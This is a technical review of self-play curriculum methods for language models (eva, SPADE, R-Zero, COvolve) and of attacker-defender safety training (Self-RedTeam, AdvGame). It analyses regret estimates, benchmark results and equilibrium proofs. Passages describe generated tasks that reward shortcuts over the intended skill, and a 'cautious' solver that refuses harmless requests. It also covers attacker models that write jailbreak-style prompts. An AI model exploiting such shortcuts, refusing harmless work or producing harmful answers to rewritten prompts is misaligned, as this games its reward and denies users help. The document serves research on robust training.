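Best minus average estimates regret accurately for prompts the solver usually answers well, but greatly underestimates it for prompts the solver usually fails. More responses would reduce the error, and at p = 0.05, 59 would bring the estimate to within 0.05 of true regret. They wouldn't help at p = 0, where the solver fails every time whether or not the prompt is solvable.

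Best minus worst also fails to distinguish a success rate of 5% from one of 95%. Sampling more responses makes it a worse measure of regret, because the expected gap approaches 1 for every prompt that the solver sometimes passes and sometimes fails.

When a reward model gives graded scores, both estimates measure how much the scores of the solver's responses vary. Suppose six responses to one prompt all score between 0.50 and 0.55, although a different approach would score 0.9. True regret is about 0.38, but the gap between best and worst is only 0.05. On a second prompt, the scores range from 0.3 to 0.9, the best attainable score, and average 0.7. True regret is only 0.2, but the gap is 0.6, so eva is 12 times as likely to draw the second prompt as the first.

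Errors in the reward model also widen the gap. If six responses are equally good but the reward model adds normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the expected gap between the highest and lowest scores is about 0.25.

Ye and colleagues argue that the estimate becomes more accurate as the solver improves, because the best sampled response gets closer to the best attainable. This is reasonable for prompts the solver sometimes answers well. But estimated regret can also fall because the solver's responses have become more alike without getting better, in which case true regret has not fallen.

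In practice, eva's generator looks for prompts to which the solver gives both good and bad responses. Ye and colleagues describe this as a sign that the solver can improve on a prompt but has not yet mastered it. Such prompts also suit the training methods. If all the responses have the same score, DPO has no meaningful way to pick a better and a worse one. By the formula in the first section, people prefer the higher-scoring response 55% of the time when the scores differ by 0.2, and 88% of the time when they differ by 2. A large gap therefore gives DPO a more reliable pair to learn from, even if the gap is a poor measure of regret.

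### Win rates with offline training

The experiments used the reward model ArmoRM-8B and prompts from UltraFeedback, a collection written mostly by people. The main test was Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts drawn from real users' queries. For each prompt, a version of GPT-4 compares the solver's response with one from an older version of GPT-4, and the win rate summarises these comparisons. Gemma-2-9B began with a win rate of 41.3%.

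Ye and colleagues tried eva with four offline training methods, DPO, SPPO, SimPO and ORPO. SPPO uses a reward model that compares responses in pairs, and SimPO and ORPO don't use the reference model that DPO requires. The solver trained for one round on human prompts, then for a second on either eva's prompts or 10,000 new human prompts.

| Training method | After one round | Second round with eva | Second round with new human prompts |
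|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 51.6% | 60.1% | 59.8% |
| SPPO | 55.7% | 58.9% | 57.7% |
| SimPO | 52.3% | 60.7% | 54.6% |
| ORPO | 54.8% | 60.3% | 57.2% |

Eva improved the win rate with all four methods. With DPO the gain was 8.5 points, although the text of the conference paper gives it as 10.6. New human prompts improved the DPO solver almost as much, so a developer who had more prompts could have achieved most of that gain without eva. Eva's practical advantage is that it needs no new human prompts. It also outperformed new human prompts by 6.1 points with SimPO and 3.1 points with ORPO.

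On MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part conversations that GPT-4 rates out of 10, eva raised the DPO solver's average from 8.66 to 8.90. Most of the improvement was in answers to the follow-up question, where the rating rose from 8.32 to 8.75. Ye and colleagues hypothesize that the rewritten prompts resemble follow-up questions.

### Win rates with online training

The online experiments used two training methods, RLOO and OAIF. RLOO samples several responses to a prompt and makes those that score above the others' average more likely. OAIF is an online form of DPO. Every eva run began with the same 10,000 human prompts. The table includes the total number of prompts used in training because the runs differ in length.

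| Training | Total prompts | Arena-Hard, RLOO | Arena-Hard, OAIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human prompts | 10,000 | 52.6% | 52.1% |
| Eva | 10,000 | 57.3% | 55.0% |
| Eva | 20,000 | 60.5% | 60.4% |
| Eva | 30,000 | 62.4% | 61.7% |
| Human prompts | 60,000 | 62.7% | not reported |

At equal training length, eva's advantage was 4.7 points with RLOO and 2.9 with OAIF. The headline rise with RLOO, from 52.6% to 62.4%, is larger partly because the 62.4% run trained on three times as many prompts. Eva also came within 0.3 points of the longest run on human prompts while using a sixth as many human prompts and half the total training, which may be the most useful comparison.

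The buffer settings had little effect on the online results. Making eight rewrites of each selected prompt instead of four raised the final RLOO result from 62.4% to 63.0%. Taking a quarter of each mixed batch from the buffer, instead of half, lowered it to 61.3%, and taking three quarters lowered it to 62.0%.

### Little change on mathematics and knowledge tests

Eva's gains did not carry over to tests with fixed correct answers. Ye and colleagues measured accuracy on six such tests after offline training with DPO and SPPO. The three below are GSM8K (school mathematics problems), GSM-Plus (a harder variant of GSM8K), and MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning across many subjects).

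| Solver | GSM8K | GSM-Plus | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 24.64% | 18.62% | 52.08% |
| DPO | 24.56% | 18.50% | 52.63% |
| DPO, then eva | 24.26% | 17.96% | 53.03% |
| SPPO | 24.79% | 18.42% | 52.70% |
| SPPO, then eva | 25.40% | 18.88% | 52.47% |

Adding eva changed the score on each of the six tests by at most 0.61 points. Ye and colleagues reasonably interpret this as evidence that eva preserves the solver's other abilities. Preference training optimizes a model for responses people like and need not add knowledge.

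The mathematics results are harder to reconcile with the rest, because eva shifted training towards mathematics and coding prompts, and the solver's MT-Bench ratings in those categories rose. In one published example, a number leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 10, and the task is to find the remainder when twice that number is divided by 4. The solver trained with eva correctly answers 0, while the one trained with DPO alone answers 2. A few better answers like this can raise a rating based on 80 conversations, but the larger tests show no general improvement in calculation.

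### Separating the causes

The second round of training, the rewriting and the weighting could each have contributed to the 8.5-point gain with DPO, so Ye and colleagues ran versions that removed or changed one part at a time. All the runs in the table follow the same first round of DPO, which reached 51.6%.

| Second round of training | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|
| Selected original prompts, no rewriting | 55.3% |
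| Rewriting, prompts chosen uniformly | 57.5% |
| Rewriting, weighted by best minus worst (eva's default) | 60.1% |
| Rewriting, weighted by best minus average | 60.0% |
| Rewriting, weighted by best minus second best | 60.0% |
| Rewriting, weighted by average score | 58.5% |
| Rewriting, weighted by inverse of average score | 56.7% |
| Rewriting, weighted by variance of scores | 54.8% |
| Rewriting, weighted by inverse of best minus worst | 52.3% |

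Uniform rewriting and a second round of training together gained 5.9 points, and regret weighting added the other 2.6. The same gain can also be split into 3.7 points from training on selected prompts without rewriting them and 4.8 from rewriting. The 4.8 figure probably overstates the benefit of rewriting, because the run without it used only the selected prompts, by default a quarter of the total. Neither split isolates the effect of a second round of training on all the original prompts.

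Inverse weighting, which favours prompts with small gaps, lost almost all of the gain. This is good evidence that large gaps are useful, but not that they are useful because they indicate regret. Prompts with small gaps also give DPO unreliable pairs, so inverse weighting would do harm even if the gap had nothing to do with regret.

The three gap scores produce win rates within 0.1 points of each other, although they would favour prompts of different difficulty if responses were graded pass/fail. With six responses and a success rate of p, best minus second best is 1 only when exactly one response succeeds. Its expected value is 6p(1 − p)⁵, which peaks at p = 1/6, or about 0.17. The other two scores peak at about 0.30 and 0.50. Reward-model scores are not pass/fail, so the comparison is loose, but these results also give no sign that a closer estimate of regret leads to better training.

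The poor result for variance is puzzling. Ye and colleagues report that variance correlates only weakly with the gap and so cannot replace it. For any six scores, however, the variance must lie between one twelfth and one quarter of the squared gap between the best and worst. Weighting by variance should therefore favour many of the same prompts, but more strongly. In the earlier example with gaps of 0.2 and 0.6, it might choose the prompt with the larger gap 90% of the time instead of 75%. Either this extra concentration does a lot of harm, or chance explains part of the 5.3-point difference.

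Greedy selection rewrites the prompts with the largest gaps instead of sampling by weight, which is closer to what the minimax-regret generator should do. It brought no benefit, reaching 59.5%, only 0.6 points below the default. This is some evidence against the first explanation.

The rewriting method made at least as much difference as the weighting. Ye and colleagues replaced EvolInstruct with three alternatives while keeping the regret weights. Instructions to increase only complexity reached 60.6%, instructions to improve quality reached 58.7%, and a method that generates variations independently reached 57.2%. Better reward models helped slightly. Replacing ArmoRM with a 27-billion-parameter model raised the DPO result to 60.3%, and a larger pairwise model raised the SPPO result from 58.9% to 60.2%.

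The prompts also became harder over time, which Ye and colleagues present as evidence of a curriculum. A Gemini model rated their complexity at 2.90 out of 5 before rewriting, then 3.84, 3.92 and 3.98 after successive rounds. Most of the increase came in the first round, and many of the rewriting instructions were to make prompts harder. Rewriting prompts uniformly, without the regret estimate, would probably have raised the ratings too, so the increase is weak evidence that the regret estimate produced the curriculum.

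### Chance, answer length and shrinking gains

The settings for the offline experiments list a single random seed, 42, so the published win rates don't show how much results would vary between runs. The test itself adds uncertainty. If each of the 500 Arena-Hard prompts gave an independent win or loss, the standard error would be about 2.2 points for a 60% win rate and about 3.1 points for the difference between two solvers, or somewhat less for the difference because both solvers answer the same prompts. The 8.5-point gain is much larger than this, and it is more convincing because every training method showed an improvement. The 2.6-point gain from weighting could be partly or entirely chance, especially since the weighting comparisons used only offline DPO.

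One baseline also varies surprisingly with training set size. The table shows successive rounds of DPO on new human prompts and on eva's prompts, with 10,000 or 20,000 prompts per round. Each eva run starts from the DPO solver in the first column.

| Training | First DPO round | Next round | Round after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human prompts, 10,000 per round | 51.6% | 59.8% | 61.2% |
| Eva, 10,000 per round | 51.6% | 60.1% | 62.0% |
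| Human prompts, 20,000 per round | 53.2% | 47.0% | 46.8% |
| Eva, 20,000 per round | 53.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% |

The second round gained 8.2 points with 10,000 new human prompts but lost 6.2 with 20,000. Ye and colleagues suggest that Eva may be more stable over long training, but the settings may also have been a poor fit for the larger human set. They acknowledge that they didn't have time to search extensively for good settings. Either way, differences of two or three points between single runs deserve caution.

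Longer answers may explain some of the gains, because language-model judges tend to rate them higher. A round with eva made the DPO solver's answers on Arena-Hard 13% longer on average, while new human prompts made them 10% longer. AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 general instructions, also reports a win rate corrected for length. With DPO, eva raised the uncorrected rate from 51.7% to 55.5%, but the corrected rate only from 55.0% to 55.4%. New human prompts did slightly better on both. The corrected rate rose by 1.6 points with SimPO and 2.2 with ORPO. With online RLOO and 30,000 prompts, it rose from 54.2% to 61.0%, so length does not account for most of that improvement.

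Eva's gains shrank as training continued. With 10,000 prompts per round, eva reached 60.1% after the first round, 62.0% after the second and 62.2% after the third. Besides the reward model's unfamiliarity with the new prompts, Ye and colleagues suggest three reasons. Offline training uses responses from an earlier version of the solver, which become less informative as the solver changes. Networks can also lose some of their ability to learn during long training. Finally, the prompts may become too hard for the solver to produce good responses to learn from.

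To address the last problem, they had the solver improve its best response to each prompt before training on it. The win rate after one round rose from 60.1% to 61.9%. This change also addresses a weakness of the regret estimate's comparator, since it gives the solver a better response to imitate than the best of six ordinary attempts. However, they used the improved responses only as training data and still computed the weights from the original gaps.

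None of these tests measures the solver's worst-case regret, which minimax regret is meant to limit. Arena-Hard gives a single win rate for 500 prompts, so a solver could get worse on a rare kind of request and still score higher by improving on common ones. The closest published evidence is the breakdown of MT-Bench into eight categories, with only about ten conversations in each. A direct test would collect many responses to each of a large set of held-out prompts, from the solver and several strong models, and use the best response to each prompt as the comparator. It would then retest the solver, with fresh responses, on the prompts where its regret was highest, as Rutherford and colleagues did with the worst levels in their robot simulator.

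## SPADE: measuring regret with hints

Eva estimates regret by comparing a solver with its own best attempt, so the estimate is close to zero on prompts where the solver always fails. *SPADE*, which appeared in August 2026, instead lets the solver try again with a hint. A single language model writes training tasks as runnable programs, adds a hint to each one, and learns to complete the tasks without the hints. A 30-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 5.3 points higher across eight benchmarks than the strongest baseline with fixed tasks. But the regret estimate makes up only 40% of the model's reward for writing tasks, and no experiment isolates its contribution.

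### The hinted solver as comparator

Each task is a Python program with two functions. One starts an episode and returns the opening text, and the other carries out the solver's action and returns the new situation with a reward. In the paper's example, a word game, the program picks a secret five-letter word, marks the letters of each guess, and gives a reward of 1 if the solver finds the word within six guesses. The same format can hold a single question or a long series of tool calls.

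The model in its writing role, the generator, also writes a few sentences of advice about the key insight or strategy. The solver attempts the task 16 times with this hint and 16 times without it. The estimated regret is

H − V = average return with the hint − average return without it.

The hinted solver therefore does the job of PAIRED's antagonist. The first two rows of the table are examples from the paper, and the last two are hypothetical.

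| Task | Without hint (V) | With hint (H) | Estimated regret | Regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fibre task | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Learning frontier |
| Audio task | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.35 | Learning frontier |
| Familiar puzzle | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | Mastered |
| Impossible puzzle | 0 | 0 | 0 | Intractable |

In the fibre task, the hint revealed almost the whole pattern of measurements the solver needed to make. In the audio task, the hint narrowed the search to a range of settings that the solver would otherwise have reached only after repeated failures.

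Learnability and eva's gaps would be zero on the fibre task, as they would on an impossible task, but the hinted attempts show that the fibre task is possible.

As in PAIRED, the estimate equals the solver's regret minus the comparator's regret. On average, H cannot exceed the best attainable score, because a policy that had memorised the hint for that program could score as well without being shown it. So apart from sampling error, the estimate is never too high, but it is too low whenever the hint doesn't help the solver enough to reach the best score. If the solver fails a solvable task even with the hint, the task looks unsolvable.

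### The reward in practice

In training, the generator's reward combines the regret estimate with a score for difficulty. The published settings suggest roughly this formula:

0.6 × difficulty score + 0.4 × min(1, max(0, H − V)/0.15).

The difficulty score is 1 if the solver wins between 40% and 60% of its attempts without the hint, and falls to zero over the next 25 percentage points on either side. The regret part reaches its maximum once the hint raises the average return by 0.15.

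If we treat the returns in the paper's examples as win rates, the fibre and audio tasks both earn the full 0.4 for regret, but the fibre task earns 0 for difficulty while the audio task earns 0.36. The audio task's total of 0.76 is almost twice the fibre task's, although its estimated regret is only about a third as large. A task that the solver wins half the time earns 0.6 even if the hint is useless. This reward favours tasks of medium difficulty, much as learnability does, and uses regret mainly to choose among them.

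The regret part is also noisy. For pass/fail attempts with a 50% success rate, the difference between two averages of 16 attempts each has a standard error of about 0.18, more than the 0.15 difference that earns full marks. By a rough calculation, a useless hint would earn about a third of the regret part by chance.

For the 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models, the average regret estimate was below zero for long stretches, partly because hints sometimes misled the solver. The formula counts negative estimates as zero. Both models still improved, which suggests that much of the improvement came from other parts of the method.

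### The training loop

In the main experiments, the tasks are text games, training lasts 400 rounds, and the generator replaces its set of 24 tasks every four rounds. Each set goes through six steps.

1. The generator receives a document, a target skill such as spatial reasoning, and high-regret examples from a memory of past tasks. It then writes a program.
2. A test loads the program, starts an episode and tries a few actions. If the program crashes, the generator tries again, up to five times.
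3. In a separate call, the model reads the program's code and writes the hint. The solver never sees the code.
4. The solver makes the attempts with and without the hint that determine estimated regret.
5. Over the four rounds, the solver makes 64 attempts at each task without the hint and trains on those alone.
6. The win rate over these attempts sets the difficulty score. An update then makes programs more likely if they earned more than others for the same skill.

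The solver's reward is its score on the task, so it gains nothing by keeping regret high.

The documents are 10,000 texts on mathematics and 5,000 on science, and they supply subjects the generator might not produce on its own. *SPICE*, which describes an earlier method that also uses documents, explains that models that write their own questions from scratch tend to improve briefly and then plateau or collapse. One reason is that these models get no information from outside their own weights. Late in training, SPADE without documents wrote the same kind of rotating-maze game 41 times in a row. By a standard measure of diversity, 100 of its tasks were equivalent to about 4 distinct ones, compared with 68 for the full method.

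The memory holds up to 200 past tasks with their regret estimates, and the generator writes variations on those with high estimates. Regret therefore influences the choice of tasks through both the memory and the reward.

The code checks are better at catching crashes than poor tasks. The generator's instructions require games that take several actions to win. In one published program from the start of training, the solver must secure its right to a car it co-owns with its grandfather. It wins immediately by asking him to transfer the title, an action listed in the opening text. A program from step 384 simulates a gas in a thermodynamic cycle, but the solver can win without calculating anything by giving the first four listed commands in order.

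In a second set of experiments, the tasks are simulated services such as banking, where the solver calls tools to follow a user's instructions. Here a language model also screens out tasks with impossible or already satisfied conditions, but it missed at least one. In a published program from step 392, the first instruction is to find the new high-priority support tickets. The instruction counts as complete if two such tickets exist, which is true from the start, so any tool call completes it.

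These are only three programs. A language model judged 97% to 98% of the games well posed, but a well-posed task can still reward the solver for something other than the intended skill.

### What the equilibrium theorem assumes

The paper analyses a simplified game in which the generator chooses a distribution over tasks to maximise the average of H − V, and the solver chooses a policy to maximise the average of V. The sets of tasks and policies are finite, and each task has one fixed hint. There are three assumptions:

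- The generator produces only valid programs.
- With the hint, every available policy achieves the best attainable score M on every task.
- For every policy, there is another that does equally well without hints on all the tasks at once.

Under these assumptions, the solver has zero regret on every valid task in any pure Nash equilibrium, meaning one where the solver uses a single policy.

The second assumption makes estimated regret equal true regret. Together, the second and third assumptions imply that some policy achieves M on every task without hints. The solver could switch to that policy, so at equilibrium its average regret on the generator's chosen tasks must be zero. If any other task had positive regret, the generator would gain by choosing it.

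The second assumption is very strong, because it requires even an untrained solver to play perfectly once it has a hint. Without it, true regret is guaranteed only to be at most v + d, where v is the largest estimated regret and d is the most by which the hinted solver falls short of M on any task. But d can be as large as 1 if the solver fails a solvable task even with the hint, and the bound then guarantees nothing. The third assumption excludes irreducible regret. The researchers acknowledge they have not proved that hint-based regret produces the best curriculum.

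The theorem also assumes that each player can change independently, but in SPADE the two players share one set of weights, so an update that improves one role also changes the other. Training can stop where the two roles' updates cancel out, even if each role could still improve on its own. For example, a weight might stay the same because raising it would improve task-writing while lowering it would improve solving. Every update to the solver also changes the comparator, which is the same solver given a hint.

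Sharing one network has an advantage over PAIRED, whose antagonist can fall behind the solver, because the hinted solver always has the solver's current skills. But according to the survey of earlier research in *SPADE*, two related methods, R-Zero and Tool-R0, both worked better with separate networks for the two roles.

### Results by model size

The researchers trained three Qwen3 models on games and tested them on eight benchmarks not used in training. They compared SPADE with a fixed set of tasks that the same Qwen3 model wrote before training began, and with RLVE, a fixed collection of 400 hand-built environments with adjustable difficulty. The table gives average scores.

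| Model | Untrained | Tasks written in advance | RLVE | SPADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 38.9 | 39.9 | 42.5 | 44.1 |
| 8B | 49.8 | 51.0 | 53.8 | 55.5 |
| 30B | 50.2 | 51.4 | 53.0 | 58.3 |

The scores for the 30B model show where the improvement came from.

| Benchmark | Untrained | RLVE | SPADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 61.5 | 56.9 | 62.8 |
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 73.5 | 69.8 | 74.4 |
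| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 70.4 | 69.8 | 75.8 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 43.2 | 42.5 | 47.3 |
| Reasoning Gym, mathematics | 45.0 | 55.8 | 63.3 |
| Reasoning Gym, algorithms | 18.0 | 24.7 | 32.1 |
| Reasoning Gym, cognition | 23.0 | 30.9 | 37.7 |
| Reasoning Gym, logic | 67.0 | 73.7 | 72.8 |

About four fifths of SPADE's total gain over the untrained model came from the four categories of Reasoning Gym, a set of generated puzzles that resemble the training games more than the other benchmarks do. The gains in science and programming were smaller but are better evidence of general improvement. Scores in competition mathematics barely changed.

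SPADE's lead over RLVE was 1.6 points at 4B, 1.7 at 8B and 5.3 at 30B. Part of the increase comes from RLVE lowering the 30B model's scores on the two competition mathematics benchmarks. Without those benchmarks, the lead still grows from 2.6 points at 4B to 5.3 at 30B.

SPADE also improved all three models on tests of tool use. The table gives scores before and after training.

| Model | BFCL v4 multi-turn | τ²-bench | ACEBench-Agent |
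|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 22.0 → 32.3 | 31.0 → 34.8 | 48.4 → 57.3 |
| 8B | 35.4 → 41.8 | 26.2 → 29.5 | 60.0 → 69.0 |
| 30B | 49.0 → 54.7 | 49.0 → 52.6 | 62.0 → 75.9 |

The researchers did not train a baseline on fixed tool-use tasks, so these results don't show whether adapting the tasks helped. Instead, they quote the published scores of other systems, which used different training data. At 8B, EnvScaler scored 41.9 on BFCL, level with SPADE, and 72.5 on ACEBench-Agent, ahead of SPADE.

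### Which parts of the method matter

The researchers also removed or replaced parts of the method at 30B. Each variant's score comes from the point in training where its average on the same eight benchmarks was highest, which somewhat inflates every score.

| Version | Average score | Training step |
|---|---|---|
| Full SPADE | 58.3 | 303 |
| Learning-progress reward | 55.9 | not given |
| Two target skills instead of six | 53.7 | 399 |
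| No documents | 53.5 | 111 |
| No memory | 53.2 | 111 |
| Fixed tasks written by GPT-5.5 | 53.0 | 175 |
| No memory and no training of the generator | 40.5 | 271 |

The learning-progress reward is higher the further the solver's return on a task is above or below its recent average for the same skill. If that average is 0.5, the reward is highest for tasks the solver always wins or always loses, although it can't learn anything from either. Using this reward still produced 70% of SPADE's gain.

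The 2.4-point advantage over the learning-progress signal is the paper's main evidence for hint-based regret. But the full SPADE reward also includes the difficulty score, which favors tasks that the solver wins about half the time, and the learning-progress version lacks this score. The advantage could therefore come entirely from the difficulty score. A fair test of regret would compare the full reward with the difficulty score alone, but the paper doesn't report this comparison.

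Documents and memory each made about twice as much difference as the choice of reward. When either was removed, the solver stopped improving early. The score of 40.5, almost ten points below the untrained model's, is harder to interpret because that version had neither memory nor a trained generator. The researchers did not test a version with memory and an untrained generator.

### Hints that reveal a secret

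A hint can raise the solver's score without pointing to a skill it could learn. In the paper's word game, for example, the program always picks from the same four words. A hint that listed them would let the solver win every time without technically revealing the answer, but the list would be useless in any other game.

A hypothetical program has a red lever and a blue lever. The red one always opens the door, but nothing in the text indicates this. A solver without the hint guesses correctly half the time, and a solver with the hint always succeeds. Regret is therefore 0.5, but it is irreducible if another program with the same text could use the blue lever. The generator would earn 0.6 for difficulty and 0.4 for regret, the highest possible reward. With 64 levers, it would earn only the 0.4 for regret, because the solver without the hint would almost never win. The difficulty score therefore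 discourages secrets that are hard to guess but not easy ones.

*SPADE* has several partial safeguards against this. The instructions for writing hints forbid revealing the exact answer, although the paper describes no automatic check. Each attempt starts from a new random seed, so a hint cannot reveal a secret that the program draws afresh every time, but it can still reveal anything fixed in the code. For tool-use tasks, the screening model also rejects conditions that the solver cannot work out. Games have no equivalent check, and their instructions call for hidden information that the solver must discover by acting. The equilibrium theorem's third assumption excludes arbitrary secrets.

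The improvement on outside benchmarks is good evidence that such tasks did not dominate training, but the paper doesn't measure how common they were. One could look for them by taking the solver's successful attempts with the hint and calculating how probable the same actions are without it. If the hint supplied an arbitrary fact, those actions would usually remain improbable without it, even after training on similar tasks. The generator could then receive less reward for such hints.

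### Rewards based on solve rate or uncertainty

Two methods from 2025, Absolute Zero and R-Zero, also have language models write their own training questions, but estimate difficulty without hints. In Absolute Zero, one model writes and answers questions about short programs, and a computer checks the answers by running the code. The basic reward for writing a question is 1 − p, where p is the model's success rate on it. This equals true regret if the question is solvable.

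R-Zero uses two copies of a model, one to write questions and one to solve them, and needs no answer key. It rewards the question-writer when the solver's answers to the same question disagree. If a share s of the answers match the most common one, the reward is 1 − 2 × |s − 0.5|, which is highest when s is one half. According to *SPADE*, R-Zero's improvement levelled off after a few rounds.

The table applies these rewards to four hypothetical tasks in which the solver gives only one wrong answer and the hint always leads to success.

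| Solver's answers | True regret | 1 − p | R-Zero's reward | SPADE's hint gap | SPADE's full reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always correct | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Correct 10% of the time | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Guesses an arbitrary secret, correct half the time | 0.5 (irreducible) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

R-Zero's reward is low in the third row because the solver is consistently wrong, which gets the same reward as being consistently right. The hint gap matches true regret there, but SPADE's full reward again favours the task of medium difficulty. None of the rewards distinguishes between a skill the solver could learn and an arbitrary secret.

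### COvolve's mixture of policies

*COvolve* (Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) uses maximin reward instead of regret. GPT-5.2 writes both the levels and the policies that play them as Python programs, so the solver is a collection of short programs rather than a neural network being trained. The levels are grid mazes, two-dimensional navigation problems and driving scenarios. Each round has four steps.

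1. GPT-5.2 writes several revisions of the latest policy, and the one that does best on the newest level joins the collection.
2. Every policy plays every level, typically over 100 episodes, which gives a table of success rates.
3. The program calculates the mixture of policies whose lowest average success rate on any level is highest.
4. GPT-5.2 writes several revisions of the latest level, and the one on which this mixture does worst joins the list.

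For example, suppose one policy succeeds 90% of the time on the first level and 30% on the second, while another succeeds 40% and 80% of the time. Their lowest success rates are 30% and 40%. Using the first policy in 40% of episodes and the second in the rest gives 60% on both levels. COvolve can keep such an equilibrium mixture because its policies are small programs that need little storage and compute. Training a single large network rarely provides one. Sygkounas and colleagues found that the mixture prevented forgetting, while keeping only the latest policy lost the ability to complete earlier levels.

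Like maximin reward, COvolve handles impossible tasks poorly. If an impossible level were added to the list, step 3 could no longer choose between mixtures. In the mazes, COvolve avoids this with hand-written rules that check whether a level is feasible. Sygkounas and colleagues suggest that regret could eventually help avoid unsolvable levels. If every level is fully solvable, maximin reward and minimax regret agree.

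## Attacker and defender training for safety: worst-case reward in place of regret

Safety training often uses a game like COvolve's, in which the generator tries to lower the solver's reward instead of raising regret. Researchers call the generator the attacker and the solver the defender. The generator writes prompts to elicit harmful answers, the solver learns to answer safely, and a third model, the judge, scores the answers. In mazes, a generator that minimises reward builds impossible levels. Minimising reward is less of a problem in safety training, because the solver can always decline a harmful request. But training must also include harmless requests, so that the solver doesn't learn to refuse everything, and then minimising reward and maximising regret can favour different prompts.

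### When the two objectives choose the same solver

As explained in the first section, maximin reward and minimax regret pick the same solver when the best attainable score is the same on every prompt, because regret is then a constant minus reward. Harmful requests meet this condition if the judge gives full marks for safely refusing any of them.

If the best attainable scores instead lie between a and b, the maximin solver's largest regret exceeds the smallest that any solver can achieve by at most b − a. A solver whose lowest reward is w has a largest regret between a − w and b − w. The maximin solver has the highest possible lowest reward, w*, so its largest regret is at most b − w*, and every other solver's is at least a − w*.

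A hypothetical example involving refusals of harmless requests shows how the rules differ. Each such refusal scores 0.2. The third prompt asks for an obscure fact that no available solver gives reliably, and a wrong answer scores lower than a refusal.

| Prompt | Best attainable | Cautious solver | Helpful solver | Regret of cautious | Regret of helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |
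| Harmless question that sounds dangerous | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Harmless question about an obscure fact | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.15 |

Maximin reward selects the cautious solver because its lowest score is 0.2, compared with 0.15 for the helpful solver. Minimax regret selects the helpful solver because its largest regret is 0.15, compared with 0.8 for the cautious one. The maximin choice depends on the obscure question, although neither solver can gain much on it. Without that question, the best attainable score is 1.0 in every remaining case, and both rules select the helpful solver.

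Developers can also make the top scores equal by having the judge record only whether the solver answered or refused. Any answer to a harmless question then earns the top score, so the two rules agree again, but training no longer rewards good answers over poor ones.

### Early versions of the game

Paul Christiano's 2018 essay *Techniques for optimizing worst-case performance* argued that good average performance is not enough when a single failure could do irreversible damage. It discussed adversarial training, interpretability and formal verification as possible remedies.

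Zheng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Optimal LLM Alignments Using Two-Player Games*, trained two language models in turn. The solver maximised the judge's score r, while the generator maximised

D(x) − average of r(x, y) over the solver's responses,

where D(x) is higher for prompts unlike earlier ones. Regret has the same form, with the best attainable score M(x) in place of D(x). The novelty bonus keeps the generator from settling on a single prompt, but unlike M(x) it would still reward a novel prompt that no solver could answer well.

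The bonus accounted for most of the improvement. On a set of harmful prompts collected by Anthropic, ordinary RLHF left a harmful-answer rate of 10.9%. The game reduced it to 9.3% without the bonus and to 4.5% with it. Zheng and colleagues also prove that the policies converge to a Nash equilibrium at a rate of 1/√T over T rounds, but the proof covers only the average of all rounds' policies and assumes exact optimisation in each round.

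*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes Self-RedTeam, a method in which one network plays both generator and solver. The generator rewrites harmful and harmless requests from a fixed collection. The solver loses points for harmful answers and needless refusals, and the generator gains what the solver loses, apart from some formatting and accuracy terms.

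Their theorem is that at a Nash equilibrium, the judge rates the solver's answer to every prompt as safe. Unsafe answers score −1, safe ones score at least 0, and a bare refusal scores 0. If the solver answered some prompt unsafely, the generator could send that prompt every time, so the solver's average score at equilibrium could be no higher than −1. But the solver could score 0 by refusing every prompt, so this would not be an equilibrium.

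A solver that refuses everything also satisfies the theorem's conclusion, so the theorem does not guarantee helpfulness. Liu and colleagues suggest allowing only solvers that don't refuse needlessly, and state that the theorem still applies. However, this restriction excludes the solver that the proof uses as a fallback. The proof would instead need a fallback that can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, so that it refuses every harmful prompt and safely answers every harmless one.

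Self-RedTeam reduced Qwen2.5-14B's rate of harmful answers on WildJailbreak, a set of requests rewritten to get past safety training, from 74.2% to 37.2%. Training on fixed prompts reduced it only to 50.5%. After Self-RedTeam training, Qwen2.5-14B's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 36.9% to 38.1%, but Llama-3.1-8B's fell from 24.7% to 21.4%.

Part of the helpfulness came from also training the solver to imitate its original answers to ordinary requests. Without this, the harmful-answer rate was lower still, at 27.2%, but the AlpacaEval win rate fell to 21.0%. Without private reasoning before answering, the Llama solver answered only 52.8% of harmless prompts that resembled attacks, compared with 93.6% for the full method.

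### AdvGame: a game that is not zero-sum

AdvGame, first released in December 2025, uses separate networks for the attacker and the defender. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) argue that a network able to write harmful prompts on request is necessarily unsafe as a defender.

AdvGame also changes the generator's reward. The judge prefers solver responses that comply with harmless requests and redirect harmful ones towards safe, related information. In a zero-sum game, the generator could therefore succeed by making the solver write gibberish, which does neither. AdvGame instead rewards the generator when the solver complies with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one. The table illustrates the difference with invented scores.

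| Response to a harmful request | Solver's reward | Generator's reward if zero-sum | Generator's reward in AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, relevant redirection | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful answer | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Regret would not solve this problem, because a better response was available in both of the last two rows, so both have a regret of 1. With AdvGame's solution, however, the rewards no longer cancel, so the minimax theorem does not apply and an equilibrium does not limit the solver's largest regret. If some prompts still produce gibberish, the generator has no incentive to find them.

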